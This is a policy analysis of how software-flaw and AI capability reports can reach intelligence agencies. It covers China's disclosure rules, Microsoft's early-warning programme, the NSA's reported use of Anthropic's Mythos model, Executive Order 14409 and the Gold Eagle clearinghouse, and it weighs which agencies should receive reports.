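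Later changes to the database are harder to explain innocently. When Recorded Future looked again in 2018, it found that the database had changed the original publication dates of at least 267 flaws, according to iTnews' *China delayed flaw notification to exploit them*. Recorded Future thought this was an attempt to hide the delays. But every flaw in the study was already public, so at most the ministry slowed warnings to Chinese users. That would be a case of offence displacing defence, but it isn't proof that spies exploited something they had learned in confidence.

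The best evidence of hackers using a particular discovery comes from a contest. In 2017 China stopped its researchers from travelling to hacking competitions abroad, where they had been demonstrating flaws for large prizes, and it later started its own, the Tianfu Cup. Qixun Zhao of the security company Qihoo 360 won $200,000 at the 2018 event for an iPhone exploit he called Chaos. Someone then used an iPhone exploit against Uyghurs, a persecuted minority in western China. Apple and American intelligence sources told *MIT Technology Review* that it was Chaos, according to Threatpost. The attacks began straight after the contest and went on for about two months, until Apple released a fix, according to Techdirt's *Chinese Government's Hacker Competition Is Being Used To Find Exploits* (2021).

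Zhao denies any involvement and told the magazine that he couldn't remember who received his code. There is good evidence that the code was used, but nobody has documented the handover. Leaked files from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, provide some of the missing evidence. In one chat, employees mentioned asking the Ministry of Public Security for zero-days from the Tianfu Cup, which makes sense only if they believed the police had them (Insurance Journal, 2025). At the 2021 event, on 16 and 17 October, a contestant revealed a flaw in Microsoft's Exchange email software, and Microsoft saw attackers using it by 21 October. The reporting rule was in force by then, but the contest alone would explain how quickly the attacks began.

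One episode is evidence against this pattern. On 24 November 2021 an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba told the Apache Software Foundation about a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component inside thousands of programs. The flaw became public on 9 December. The Chinese government later told the US Cyber Safety Review Board that Alibaba had informed the industry ministry on 13 December, far outside the 48-hour limit, if that limit applied to flaws in other organizations' products. The board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) drew on classified as well as public information. It found some activity in the first days of December that looked like testing of the engineer's demonstration, but nothing to confirm that Chinese state hackers or anyone else had used the flaw in an attack before 9 December.

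In this case, where the dates are well documented, the ministry apparently heard too late to gain an advantage. Press reports suggested that it punished Alibaba. The board asked the ministry about this but got no answer, and it worried that such a penalty would discourage other Chinese researchers from following normal disclosure practice.

### Microsoft's early warnings to security companies

A report can also reach a government through a private company that receives it in confidence. Since 2008, Microsoft has used its Active Protections Program to tell selected security firms about flaws before it patches them, so they can prepare protection for their customers. Most firms learn of a flaw 24 hours before the patch, and a smaller, vetted group learns up to two weeks before, according to The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025). Members sign a non-disclosure agreement and promise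 not to take part in attacks. Microsoft announced in its *MAPP Update* (2012) that it had removed a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaching its agreement.

The programme came under suspicion again in July 2025, when hackers broke into many organisations through SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. Microsoft had told members about the flaw on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro, quoted in Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. ProPublica reported that Microsoft's analysis found Chinese hackers exploiting SharePoint as early as 7 July, the day before the patch. Childs thought the most likely explanation was that someone in the programme had used the information to create the exploits.

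The dates are consistent with a leak, but hackers could also have found the flaw themselves or stolen the details from an honest member. Microsoft investigated, and its spokesman said in August that there were "multiple working theories on the cause", according to Claims Journal (2025). The Chinese embassy in Washington said it was not familiar with the details of the suspected leak. No one has publicly named a member as the source or shown that a member passed the warning to the Chinese state.

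Microsoft cut back early warnings anyway. The change, made in July, applied to members in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", according to a spokesman quoted in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). That would include China, home to at least a dozen members. The change is a sensible response to uncertainty because it depends on what the law requires of recipients, so Microsoft doesn't have to prove that any of them misused a warning. The non-disclosure agreement was a poor safeguard by comparison, because a company whose government demands a report must break either its promise to Microsoft or its obligation to the government, and the government can more easily punish it.

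Shutting members out delays protection for their customers, some of which are hospitals and small businesses with no part in espionage. Adam Kozy, who runs a consultancy on Chinese hacking, told The Wire China that having Chinese members was still worthwhile because it shows the United States what China can do. He also said that Chinese hackers had learned of a Microsoft flaw before its patch on earlier occasions, and that there seemed to have been little investigation of which members were behaving responsibly.

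AI developers who give outside companies early access to a model or its findings face the same problem. Before sending anything, they can ask each recipient which governments it must report to, how soon, and whether its overseas offices or parent company have separate reporting duties. A recipient that can't answer should get the details only when the patch comes out.

### Flaws that American agencies handed over

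Intelligence agencies also disclose flaws they could exploit. On 14 January 2020 Microsoft patched a serious flaw in Windows and publicly credited the NSA with reporting it. The flaw was in the code that checks digital certificates, which computers use to verify who made a program or who runs a website. An attacker could forge a certificate to make malicious software appear to come from a trusted company, or to impersonate a secure site and read the traffic. This would have been very useful to an agency that intercepts communications. Microsoft said it had seen no attacks using the flaw, so the NSA apparently didn't report it just because rivals had already found it. In 2017, by contrast, the NSA had warned Microsoft about the flaw behind EternalBlue only after losing control of the tool.

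The agency had its own reasons for disclosing the flaw, since American government departments and military contractors use Windows. It was also trying to win the trust of software companies, which explains the public credit better than the disclosure. Outsiders can't check how long the NSA had known about the flaw or whether it had exploited it before reporting it.

American officials reportedly also helped to close the iPhone flaw from the Tianfu Cup. According to the technology news site Fudzilla (2021), US surveillance detected the exploit being used against Uyghurs, and the government told Apple, which quickly released a patch. The decision must have been much easier than the one about Windows, since disclosure took a working tool away from Chinese intelligence and protected American iPhones.

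These two disclosures are no more representative than the cases of misuse, because an agency can gain some goodwill by publicising the flaws it discloses but has to stay silent about the ones it keeps. As far as is publicly known, neither flaw came from an outside report. The NSA apparently found the Windows flaw itself, and American surveillance detected the iPhone exploit in use. The disclosures show that an agency with hackers will sometimes choose defence, but they don't show how it treats a discovery that a company has sent it in confidence.

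## What the US government did with Claude Mythos

The NSA was using Claude Mythos Preview within about two weeks of Anthropic's announcement on 7 April 2026. By June, according to anonymous sources, the agency was working out how to use the model to hack foreign networks. It apparently got the model as one of Anthropic's partners, not through a capability report. No public evidence shows that the agency's hackers delayed a patch.

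Few of the people who described these events gave their names. Anthropic's announcements and the government's orders are official, and a senator and an NSA deputy director have spoken on the record. Almost every claim about offensive use comes from unnamed people who talked to newspapers. Other outlets then retold those stories and sometimes overstated the sources' claims in their headlines.

### April and May: partner access and a contract

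Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations and named only 12 of them. In April, Axios' *Scoop* on the NSA's access cited two unnamed sources who said the agency was using the model, one of whom said it was among the organisations Anthropic hadn't named. It was unclear how the NSA was using the model, though most other organisations with access were searching their own systems for flaws. The news was awkward for the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA and had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" during a contract dispute. The Pentagon and Anthropic declined to comment. The NSA's British counterparts said openly that they had access through their country's AI Security Institute.

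An agency with hackers had Mythos, but CISA, the US civilian cyber-defence agency, still had no access on 21 April, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). An Anthropic official said the company had briefed CISA and the Commerce Department on what the model could do, and Commerce's testing centre was reportedly trying it out. Axios could not establish whether staff cuts and turmoil at CISA were the reason it lacked access. The White House was already discussing wider federal use with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

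The first account of a specific NSA project appeared at the end of April. *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* (Curry, 2026) recounts that officials told Bloomberg the agency was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft software and comparing it with its other tools. The model's speed had reportedly impressed the agency. The officials did not say which flaws Mythos had found or whether the NSA already knew about them. An agency would run the same search to protect its own Windows computers as to break into someone else's, so the tests alone don't show which purpose the NSA had; that depends on whether it then told Microsoft about the flaws.

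In May the *New York Times* reported that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had personally approved a contract for Anthropic to keep supplying the NSA. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, the two sides were still finalising the contract, and one clause would bar the model from processing Americans' data. The exception was made because intelligence agencies did not have enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run current models from OpenAI and other companies on their classified networks, whereas Mythos could run on older chips.

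### June: embedded engineers, classified systems and a sudden cut-off

On 4 June the *Financial Times* reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. Its sources were two people familiar with the arrangement, according to Paganini (2026) in *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*. They expected the model to be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. According to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, the engineers were helping to adapt the model for "specialized applications", but it was unclear whether they were assisting with live operations or only setting the model up.

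TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* reports that the agency had begun exploring offensive use after first searching its own systems and then Microsoft's. WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its headline but notes that neither Anthropic nor the NSA had publicly confirmed the arrangement. TechRepublic's wording fits the evidence better, because the sources described preparation and did not identify an attack.

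A week later the NSA's defensive work became public by accident. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June, Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued that the government should make companies test advanced models before release. He cited General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. According to Warner, Rudd said the model had broken into nearly all of the government's classified systems in hours, not weeks. *The Economist* later quoted the remark, and social media users turned it into a story about an AI hacking the NSA.

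Unnamed officials then made two corrections. One official told Shashank Joshi, *The Economist*'s defence editor, that Warner had misunderstood Rudd. The work was a red-team exercise, in which authorised testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. On 23 June an official told the Associated Press that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the tests together. The official said Mythos had identified certain flaws within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says* has the full account. Joshi wrote that the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, and that he should have added caveats, according to Straight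 Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*.

There is reason to doubt both versions. Warner gave his name but was repeating a conversation, and an official has an obvious motive to play down flaws in secret networks. The NSA declined to comment. The accounts agree that authorised testers used Mythos on classified systems and that it found weaknesses. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* that nobody claims an outsider got in. The public does not know how many flaws the testers found, how serious they were or whether anyone has fixed them.

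Some of the testers then lost access to the model. On 12 June the administration ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was a limited version that the company had released to the public three days earlier. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company said it had to switch both models off for every customer to comply.

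Two people told Defense One that parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5 as a result, although the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under earlier arrangements. The official who spoke to Joshi said the agency's red teams lost Mythos because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's partner programme. The US order was meant to keep the technology from foreigners, but it reportedly also stopped these teams from using it on American networks. None of these accounts mentions whether the NSA's hackers lost it too.

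### From August into the autumn

By August the agency had either resumed using Mythos or never stopped. The *New York Times* reported on 16 August that the NSA had permission to use several versions of the model experimentally. Antipov (2026), in *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic*, summarises the article in Russian. The agency was testing the security of US military networks and looking for potential weak points in the infrastructure of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Antipov's text supports only a search for weak points, although his headline says the NSA was secretly testing Mythos "on" those countries' networks. An agency can do much of this search in its own laboratory, on copies of the software its targets run.

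A former senior US official said that giving up Mythos altogether would in effect be "unilateral disarmament". Other parts of the military were also finding Anthropic hard to replace. In July the Air Force told its main contractors to remove the company's products from weapons software by 1 September, but a month later it told them not to remove anything yet.

On 27 August, the NSA's deputy director gave the clearest statement on the record, saying that the agency wants access to "all" AI models. Less than five months earlier, the agency had been quietly using one company's model. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also reports that the NSA is taking a key role in the government's new voluntary testing programme, but that the deputy director would not name the companies taking part.

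News of a reorganisation of the NSA around AI came out in October. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the agency, thought it was probably necessary because of faster cyberthreats and competition in AI. He also warned that its success would depend on how well the agency carried it out while retirements put growing pressure on its workforce (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*).

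None of these accounts names a target system, an operation or a flaw. The NSA very probably did prepare to use Mythos offensively, since two newspapers with their own sources described offensive work and such work is part of the agency's job. As of December 2026, the evidence does not show that the NSA has used the model to break into anything.

### How the NSA got the capability

The first of the four links from a report to harm is that the report reaches an agency with hackers. In this case, the NSA does not seem to have needed a report. It already had partner access in April, the contract was close to completion in May, and the engineers were reportedly at work by early June. The briefing that most resembled a capability report went to CISA and the Commerce Department. Anyone, including the NSA, could read the general finding in Anthropic's public account of 7 April.

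The second link, that the agency receives something useful it lacked, is much stronger because the NSA could run the model itself. If the *Financial Times* is right, the developer's own engineers were also in the building and knew how to get the most out of the model, so the agency didn't need to learn this from a report.

It is less clear whether the NSA would have had a similar capability anyway. In June more than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders asked the administration to lift its restrictions. They wrote that the Mythos models are "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into working attacks but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Many of them regularly used other models for the same work. Freely downloadable models are also only months behind, and an intelligence agency can run them on its own machines without anyone's permission.

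The shortage of chips, however, suggests that Anthropic's cooperation mattered. An agency planning an operation against a foreign ministry is unlikely to want to send its targets and tools to a company's servers, so it needs a model that runs on its classified network. If Mythos was the only strong model that could run there on the available hardware, Anthropic's cooperation gave the NSA something it could not quickly have bought elsewhere. The White House has approved $9 billion for new AI chips, subject to a vote in Congress, and the advantage will shrink once the agencies have them. A reasonable guess is that Anthropic's help brought the capability forward by months, but nobody outside the agencies can measure that.

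As for the third link, the only reported limit on use is the clause about Americans' data, which would not prevent hacking in China or Iran. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. If its engineers were helping with offensive work, the company had presumably accepted at least some foreign espionage, so the government was not acting against Anthropic's wishes by exploiting the capabilities it had warned about.

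### Whether offensive use delayed a patch

No public evidence settles whether the NSA reported the flaws it found with Mythos or kept them. To judge the tests on Microsoft software, an outsider would need to know when the NSA found each flaw and when Microsoft learned of it, but neither the agency nor the company has published those dates. The NSA may have reported everything it found, or it may have kept some of it. Mythos may also have mostly found flaws the agency already knew about, in which case any delay began years earlier. The agency's past conduct is no guide, since it reported a serious Windows flaw in 2020 but had kept the one behind EternalBlue for about five years.

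Microsoft also had access to Mythos. It could run the model on its own source code, which the NSA may not have had, and find many of the same flaws itself. The NSA's silence about a flaw would then have hurt users only if Microsoft had missed it. This gives users some protection, but only if the software maker has access too, and most makers had none in April.

The NSA could not have hidden the model's general ability, because Anthropic had announced it publicly, and the agency does not seem to have tried. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned publicly that advanced AI could sharply change cyberattacks and cyber defence within months. An alliance that wanted its targets unprepared would not have issued that warning.

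Offence can also displace defence by using up scarce people and equipment. Six engineers who know Mythos well would have been valuable to CISA, which did not have the model in April. But no source describes a choice between the two agencies, and CISA might have struggled to use the engineers because the administration had spent the previous year reducing its capacity. The best-documented setback for defenders came from the June order instead. It took the latest models away from private security teams and reportedly from the NSA's own red teams, and it also cut off Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Straight Arrow.

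The table sets the known defensive uses beside the offensive ones.

| Use of Mythos | Who gains | Known result | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's partners search software | Everyone who uses the software, once patches arrive | More than 10,000 serious flaws by early June | Anthropic and its partners |
| Red teams test classified networks | The US government | Some flaws within hours; no account of repairs | A named senator and unnamed officials |
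| The NSA searches Microsoft software | Microsoft's users or US intelligence, depending on whether the NSA tells Microsoft | None made public | Unnamed officials |
| The NSA prepares to enter foreign networks | US intelligence | None made public | Unnamed sources in two newspapers |

The defensive gains look far larger, but the comparison is biased because agencies hide their successes and software makers announce theirs. Flaws also have to be fixed after they are found, and most of those Anthropic had reported were still open in November. The offensive gains could be considerable, because advance knowledge of an Iranian or Chinese operation might protect more Americans than several hundred patches. Supporters of the NSA's work also argue that rivals will use similar models whatever the United States does. That is a good reason to want the capability, but it doesn't affect whether the agency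 should report the flaws it finds in American products.

The two kinds of work went on at the same time, and Project Glasswing grew by about 150 organisations in the same week that the story about the engineers appeared. This is to be expected, since a general ability can be used for both. The two would conflict over particular flaws in shared software, and the public accounts leave those flaws out.

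### Whether reports matter if agencies have the models

The Mythos case supports a serious objection to worrying about capability reports. The NSA had the model by April, wants all the other models and helps to run the programme that tests them before release, so it can find flaws itself. A developer who cuts a report down to a summary hides nothing from such an agency, but may leave CISA without details it needs. Foreign agencies may not need reports either, since Curry notes that at least one unauthorised group had reportedly gained access to Mythos by May. On this view, strict rules for reports restrict only the least important way for agencies to exploit these capabilities, and they slow down the defenders who use the reports.

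This is right for the NSA and for most of what a report contains. Anyone who wants to limit offensive use in the United States should therefore pay at least as much attention to the terms on which agencies get models as to the wording of reports.

The objection fails for unpatched flaws. An agency with the same model would have to search for them again and might not find the same ones. Other models usually missed Mythos Preview's published flaws even when David gave them the right files, whereas a confidential report would lead an agency straight to each flaw. The agency may also be unable to repeat the search because it lacks the source code, which Carlini and colleagues gave the model. A company that searches its own private code can find flaws that are much harder to find from outside. If that company or Anthropic sends the results to a government, the agency gets findings it could not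 easily have produced with the model alone.

Reports can also remain useful after an agency loses access to the model, because nobody can withdraw an exploit that the agency has saved. Parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5 in June because of an order aimed at somebody else, and a developer can also withdraw a model for its own reasons. So few of the reported flaws had been patched by November that an exploit saved in the spring could still have worked in the autumn.

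Early reports also give an agency time to prepare. A developer may discover a dangerous ability partway through training, months before it gives the model to anyone. An agency that hears about it at that point knows which company to approach, can ask for access before other users and can have targets ready when the model arrives. It could then use the model against those targets before they patch their software, when a new hacking model is most useful.

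The NSA is also unusual, because few police forces, smaller militaries or foreign intelligence services have a contract with a leading developer, and Anthropic would probably refuse many of them. A leaked or forwarded report could give one of these agencies working exploits for products it could not have searched for vulnerabilities itself. The objection therefore depends on who ends up with the report, and a developer who sends one to a single office often cannot tell who else will get it.

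## Choosing which agency receives the report

A developer should normally send a capability report to a civilian office whose own staff can check it, after finding out who else will get a copy. Few civilian offices have such staff. The people best able to judge whether a model can break into a bank's network are often professional hackers, and in the United States many of them work at the NSA.

### How the possible recipients compare

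The ratings below are rough, and a particular office may be better or worse than others of its kind.

| Recipient | Expertise | Security clearance | Speed | Offensive mission | Trust among those who report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian standards or safety body | Testing models | Some staff | Quick to test, but can't order anyone to act | None | Good with AI developers |
| Cyber-defence agency | Getting systems patched | Many staff | Quick when fully staffed | Usually none | Good with software makers |
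| Intelligence agency | Finding and exploiting flaws | Nearly all staff | Quick, though secrecy can delay public warnings | Yes | Poor abroad, mixed at home |
| Weapons laboratory | One class of weapon | Nearly all staff | Slow to reach civilian defenders | Yes | Varies, since few outsiders deal with it |
| Clearinghouse outside government | Coordinating fixes | Few staff | Depends on funding | None of its own | Good with researchers |

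The receiving agency's expertise affects who else sees the report. Officials who can test a model themselves can confirm a finding from a short summary and a visit to the developer. An office without such staff has to ask another agency for help, and will usually have to show it the evidence. Cutting a civilian office's budget can therefore lead it to share more of the evidence behind reports with intelligence agencies.

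Clearance matters most for nuclear findings. A model might work out something the government has classified, and an uncleared tester who receives or passes on the answer could break the Atomic Energy Act or the Espionage Act. How those laws apply to a model's output is unsettled, so a cautious developer will want a recipient who can legally read whatever the report contains.

In the United States, the likely choice for nuclear findings is the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a part of the Department of Energy that tests AI models for nuclear risks and also maintains the country's warheads. Despite its weapons mission, sending it nuclear findings is safer than sending software flaws to the NSA. NNSA scientists already know how to build a bomb, so they are unlikely to learn much from a model's answers. An NSA hacker who reads about an unpatched browser flaw may well learn something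 new. A sender should therefore ask how much the report would add to what the agency can already do, as well as whether the agency has an offensive mission.

A clearinghouse outside government can start work without new legislation and hire people without security clearances. The obvious model is the CERT Coordination Center, the go-between for software flaws at Carnegie Mellon University. But the US Department of Defense sponsors its parent, the university's Software Engineering Institute. In 2016 a federal judge in Seattle confirmed that the institute had identified a criminal suspect's internet address during defence-funded research on Tor, a network that hides its users' identities. The FBI had obtained the address with a subpoena. The research did not involve flaws reported to the institute, but the case shows that police can compel a university to hand over information.

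### A central coordinator

The 2024 proposal for coordinated disclosure of AI capabilities would give everyone in the United States a single place to report. A report would move through four steps:

1. A finder fills in a standard online form. Outside researchers normally tell the model's developer first, but they can go directly to the government if the developer doesn't pass the finding on.
2. A coordinating office works out what kind of danger the report concerns and how urgent it is.
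3. The office sends it to a working group of defenders. CISA would lead the group on hacking, the NNSA the one on nuclear weapons, the health department the one on biological weapons and Homeland Security the one on chemical weapons.
4. The lead agency verifies the finding and organises a response with the developer. The gravest cases go to the president and the National Security Council.

The coordinating office would need about 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. At first, most of these would come from five to ten companies. The office should understand AI testing, have good relations with both developers and defenders, be impartial and keep its systems very secure.

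The proposal lists four agencies that could house the office. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau already had experience collecting such reports. The US AI Safety Institute, also in Commerce, knew the most about AI, and companies might be less afraid to report to it because its parent agency doesn't regulate them. CISA knew how to share warnings about cyberthreats. The Department of Energy had classified test facilities and links to the NNSA. A body outside government was a fallback, because the information would need strong protection.

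No intelligence agency is on that list, and the NSA isn't in the proposed working group on hacking either. This would keep reports away from U.S. government hackers better than most arrangements, although the proposal doesn't give that as a reason. It says that leaks, lost trade secrets, damaged reputations and trouble with regulators discourage companies from reporting, but it doesn't mention the possibility that the government will use the report to attack someone.

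Government misuse comes up only indirectly. The main safeguard, apart from signalling peaceful intentions to other countries, is a voluntary agreement in which defenders promise to use the information only as specified, where the law allows. Leaving trade secrets out of reports would also keep some useful material from an agency that wanted to copy the model.

The proposal's weak point is that many agencies could receive copies of a report. The coordinator could send it to a whole working group, perhaps by mailing list. Every group would include the Justice Department, to which the FBI belongs. The groups on chemical and biological weapons would include a Pentagon agency that mainly counters such weapons, and in the proposal's biological example a military laboratory confirms the finding by experiment. The most serious reports would go to the National Security Council, which includes the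 defence secretary. Each recipient has a sensible defensive role, but whoever submitted the report would have no say in which of them received it. A single coordinator would at least make the copies easier to count, because one office would know where it sent them.

### Executive Order 14409 and the NSA

Two years later, the US government gave the NSA the central role in judging AI hacking ability, which other agencies had also wanted. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, was the government's main hub for testing models and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to the Miami Herald. That month, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cited a *Washington Post* report that Commerce and the spy agencies disagreed about who should test models. White House officials had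 also discussed putting the Pentagon in charge of safety testing for AI that federal, state and local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, directs the NSA director to consult CISA and several White House officials before designating a covered frontier model. Commerce has only a consultative role in designing the voluntary scheme, according to the order's text in the Federal Register. Developers can ask the government whether an unfinished model qualifies, give the government early access to it, and help choose which other "trusted partners" get early access.

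Early access is very useful to an attacker, because the partners who wait up to 30 days for the model may include the software makers and infrastructure companies that would use it to find and fix their own flaws. If the NSA's hackers can use the model during that time, they can search for flaws before most defenders start. The order calls for "appropriate" limits on use and disclosure but doesn't define them or specify which agencies may run the model. An earlier draft would have allowed 90 days, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, so the final version shortened the possible head start.

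Developers can refuse to provide access, but they can't stop the NSA from assessing their models. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, wrote on X that a company can decline the programme but "can't decline the label". The NSA, like anyone else, can test a public model without the developer's help. Refusing mainly denies the agency early access and any version without safeguards.

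The NSA also wants to use the models. Three days after the order, the president signed a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with companies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the two documents as related. It also warns that participating companies may face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and safety tests. The 2024 proposal would have excluded architecture and training data from reports.

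A developer therefore deals with the NSA both as a tester and as a possible customer. The agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, made little distinction between the two roles when he asked in August for access to all models. DiMolfetta reported that he added that the NSA was "going to take advantage of that". *NSA Deputy Director Tim Kosiba Details Agency’s Push for Access* (Bennet, 2026) describes the aim as getting the best AI tools into the agency faster. The work may still be mostly defensive, but a company can't infer that from the word "testing".

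### What has happened since August

The White House finished the voluntary scheme in August. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) reports that the companies at a White House meeting agreed to the terms, and a source told the magazine that only a handful attended. Other developers didn't know which models the scheme covered or who the trusted partners were.

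The administration also told major developers that the scheme would not include open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) notes that this leaves it unclear how officials will assess the risks of technology they want the world to adopt. The exclusion makes little difference to offensive use, because the NSA and its foreign rivals can download such a model as soon as it comes out. It hurts defenders more, because they get no advance warning.

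Defense One (2026) reported that in September the NSA was helping to implement the order's classified tests. The government has not published which developers have provided models, which agencies have run them, or why. A company deciding whether to join has to get this information privately, and may not be able to compare it with what other companies were told.

The voluntary accord that the White House signed with AI companies on 29 September does not appear to add a duty to report capabilities to any agency. The deadlines that Reuters reported in December concern internal safety teams, outside auditors and minimum standards for companies' own controls. An agency may want to read auditors' findings, so a company should settle who can obtain the auditors' work before hiring them.

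### Where a flaw sent to Gold Eagle goes

The order also created a clearinghouse for individual flaws, which the government launched on 14 July as Gold Eagle. The Treasury leads it, which makes some sense because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. The announcement from the White House (2026) lists CISA and the Department of War as partners and includes an endorsement from Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, but doesn't mention the NSA. However, the order required the Treasury to consult the secretary of war through the NSA's director, so the NSA had a part in setting up the clearinghouse, even if it has no role there now.

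Officials and outside lawyers have described enough of the process to trace a flaw most of the way:

1. Someone submits the flaw. It arrives in VINCE, a platform for coordinating fixes that the Software Engineering Institute runs.
2. Software removes duplicates, analyses the reports and ranks them by urgency. The important ones go to analysts at the CERT Coordination Center.
3. Engineers from industry and government confirm the flaw and work on a fix.
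4. The software's maker hears about it through VINCE. Confirmed findings also go to companies that run the software, infrastructure operators and federal agencies.

Accounts differ on which system receives reports first. A spokesman for the institute told Cybersecurity Dive (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026) that VINCE would receive and analyse the reports. The law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) describes Gold Eagle as receiving reports and then using VINCE to disclose them. The order matters to the sender because the first system holds details of the flaw before the affected software's maker knows about it.

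The institute's staff and the engineers can evidently see unpatched flaws. Wiley Rein names the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War as the clearinghouse's managers, but the administration has not explained whether managing it includes reading what people submit. Federal agencies have a good reason to receive findings because they run the same software as everyone else. The NSA, for example, could receive a report of a flaw because it protects military systems, but neither the order nor the launch announcement contains a rule that would then keep the flaw from the agency's hackers.

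Much else was missing at launch. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that the administration had not specified which agency would run daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data. A senior official said that administrators were still building a system to distribute flaws without leaking them, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, although the clearinghouse was already taking them in. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists further gaps, including:

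- which companies take part
- whether every flaw gets shared in the same way
- how long participants may keep findings to themselves
- whether a software maker may warn customers outside the programme
- whether anyone has promised to write or install patches

It is also unclear whether a submitted flaw can enter the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which the government might decide to keep it secret.

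China's compulsory reporting system shows how a flaw can reach an intelligence service through a series of transfers, each with a defensive purpose. No public evidence shows that this has happened with Gold Eagle. Companies submit flaws to Gold Eagle voluntarily, and the process is meant to end with a patch. But outsiders can't rule out that flaws reach an intelligence service, because the administration hasn't published who gets copies.

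By mid-August, experts were more worried about whether the clearinghouse could handle the reports. Katie Moussouris, who helped write the international standards for handling software flaws, told Cybersecurity Dive that the CERT Coordination Center didn't have the money for enough analysts. Reports could wait for weeks or months. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. Moussouris also thought the Treasury lacked the trust that CISA and the Carnegie Mellon team have built with researchers and software makers over decades.

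A long queue of reported flaws would help attackers even if every official behaved well, because more people learn about each flaw while it waits unfixed. The stockpile would also attract foreign spies and criminals. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Moussouris asks why anyone would hack a thousand organisations when they could hit one "bug jackpot".

A sender can avoid most of this by telling the software's maker first and the clearinghouse afterwards. Dan Lorenc, who runs the security company Chainguard, expects most people to do so anyway and to use Gold Eagle for flaws that need national coordination. If the maker is already writing a patch, an intelligence agency that sees the report can exploit the flaw for days or weeks at most before the patch is released, and after that only against users who haven't installed it. The agency also can't keep the flaw secret by withholding the report.

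### Other public bodies that receive reports

Other civilian bodies also have links to agencies that attack. The links differ in how open they are and in what the body receives.

| Body | What it receives | Known route to an agency with an offensive mission |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, United States | Models to test, by agreement with developers | The NSA belongs to a testing task force that CAISI's predecessor set up in 2024 |
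| NNSA, United States | Models and findings that concern nuclear weapons | It maintains warheads itself |
| AI Security Institute, United Kingdom | Models to test, by agreement with developers | British intelligence had access to Mythos through it |
| AI Office, European Union | Reports of serious incidents and safety documents, under the AI Act | National authorities, some of whose governments run hacking operations |
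| Office of Emergency Services, California | Reports of critical safety incidents, under state law | It may pass reports to the federal government |

CAISI is the closest thing the United States has to the civilian coordinator proposed in 2024. It has no offensive mission, and developers already trust it with unreleased models. It had Mythos Preview in April, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), so a developer that wanted a civilian agency to check a hacking report could have asked CAISI that spring. But CISA, which is responsible for warning hospitals and power companies, couldn't test the model for itself.

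CAISI's position has become less certain since the executive order. In June, a US senator wrote to the administration about reports that officials had directed the centre to stop publishing its test results (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). The letter doesn't confirm those reports. If they are right, CAISI can still advise the government, but the public and smaller software makers lose a source of warnings that was independent of the NSA and the developer.

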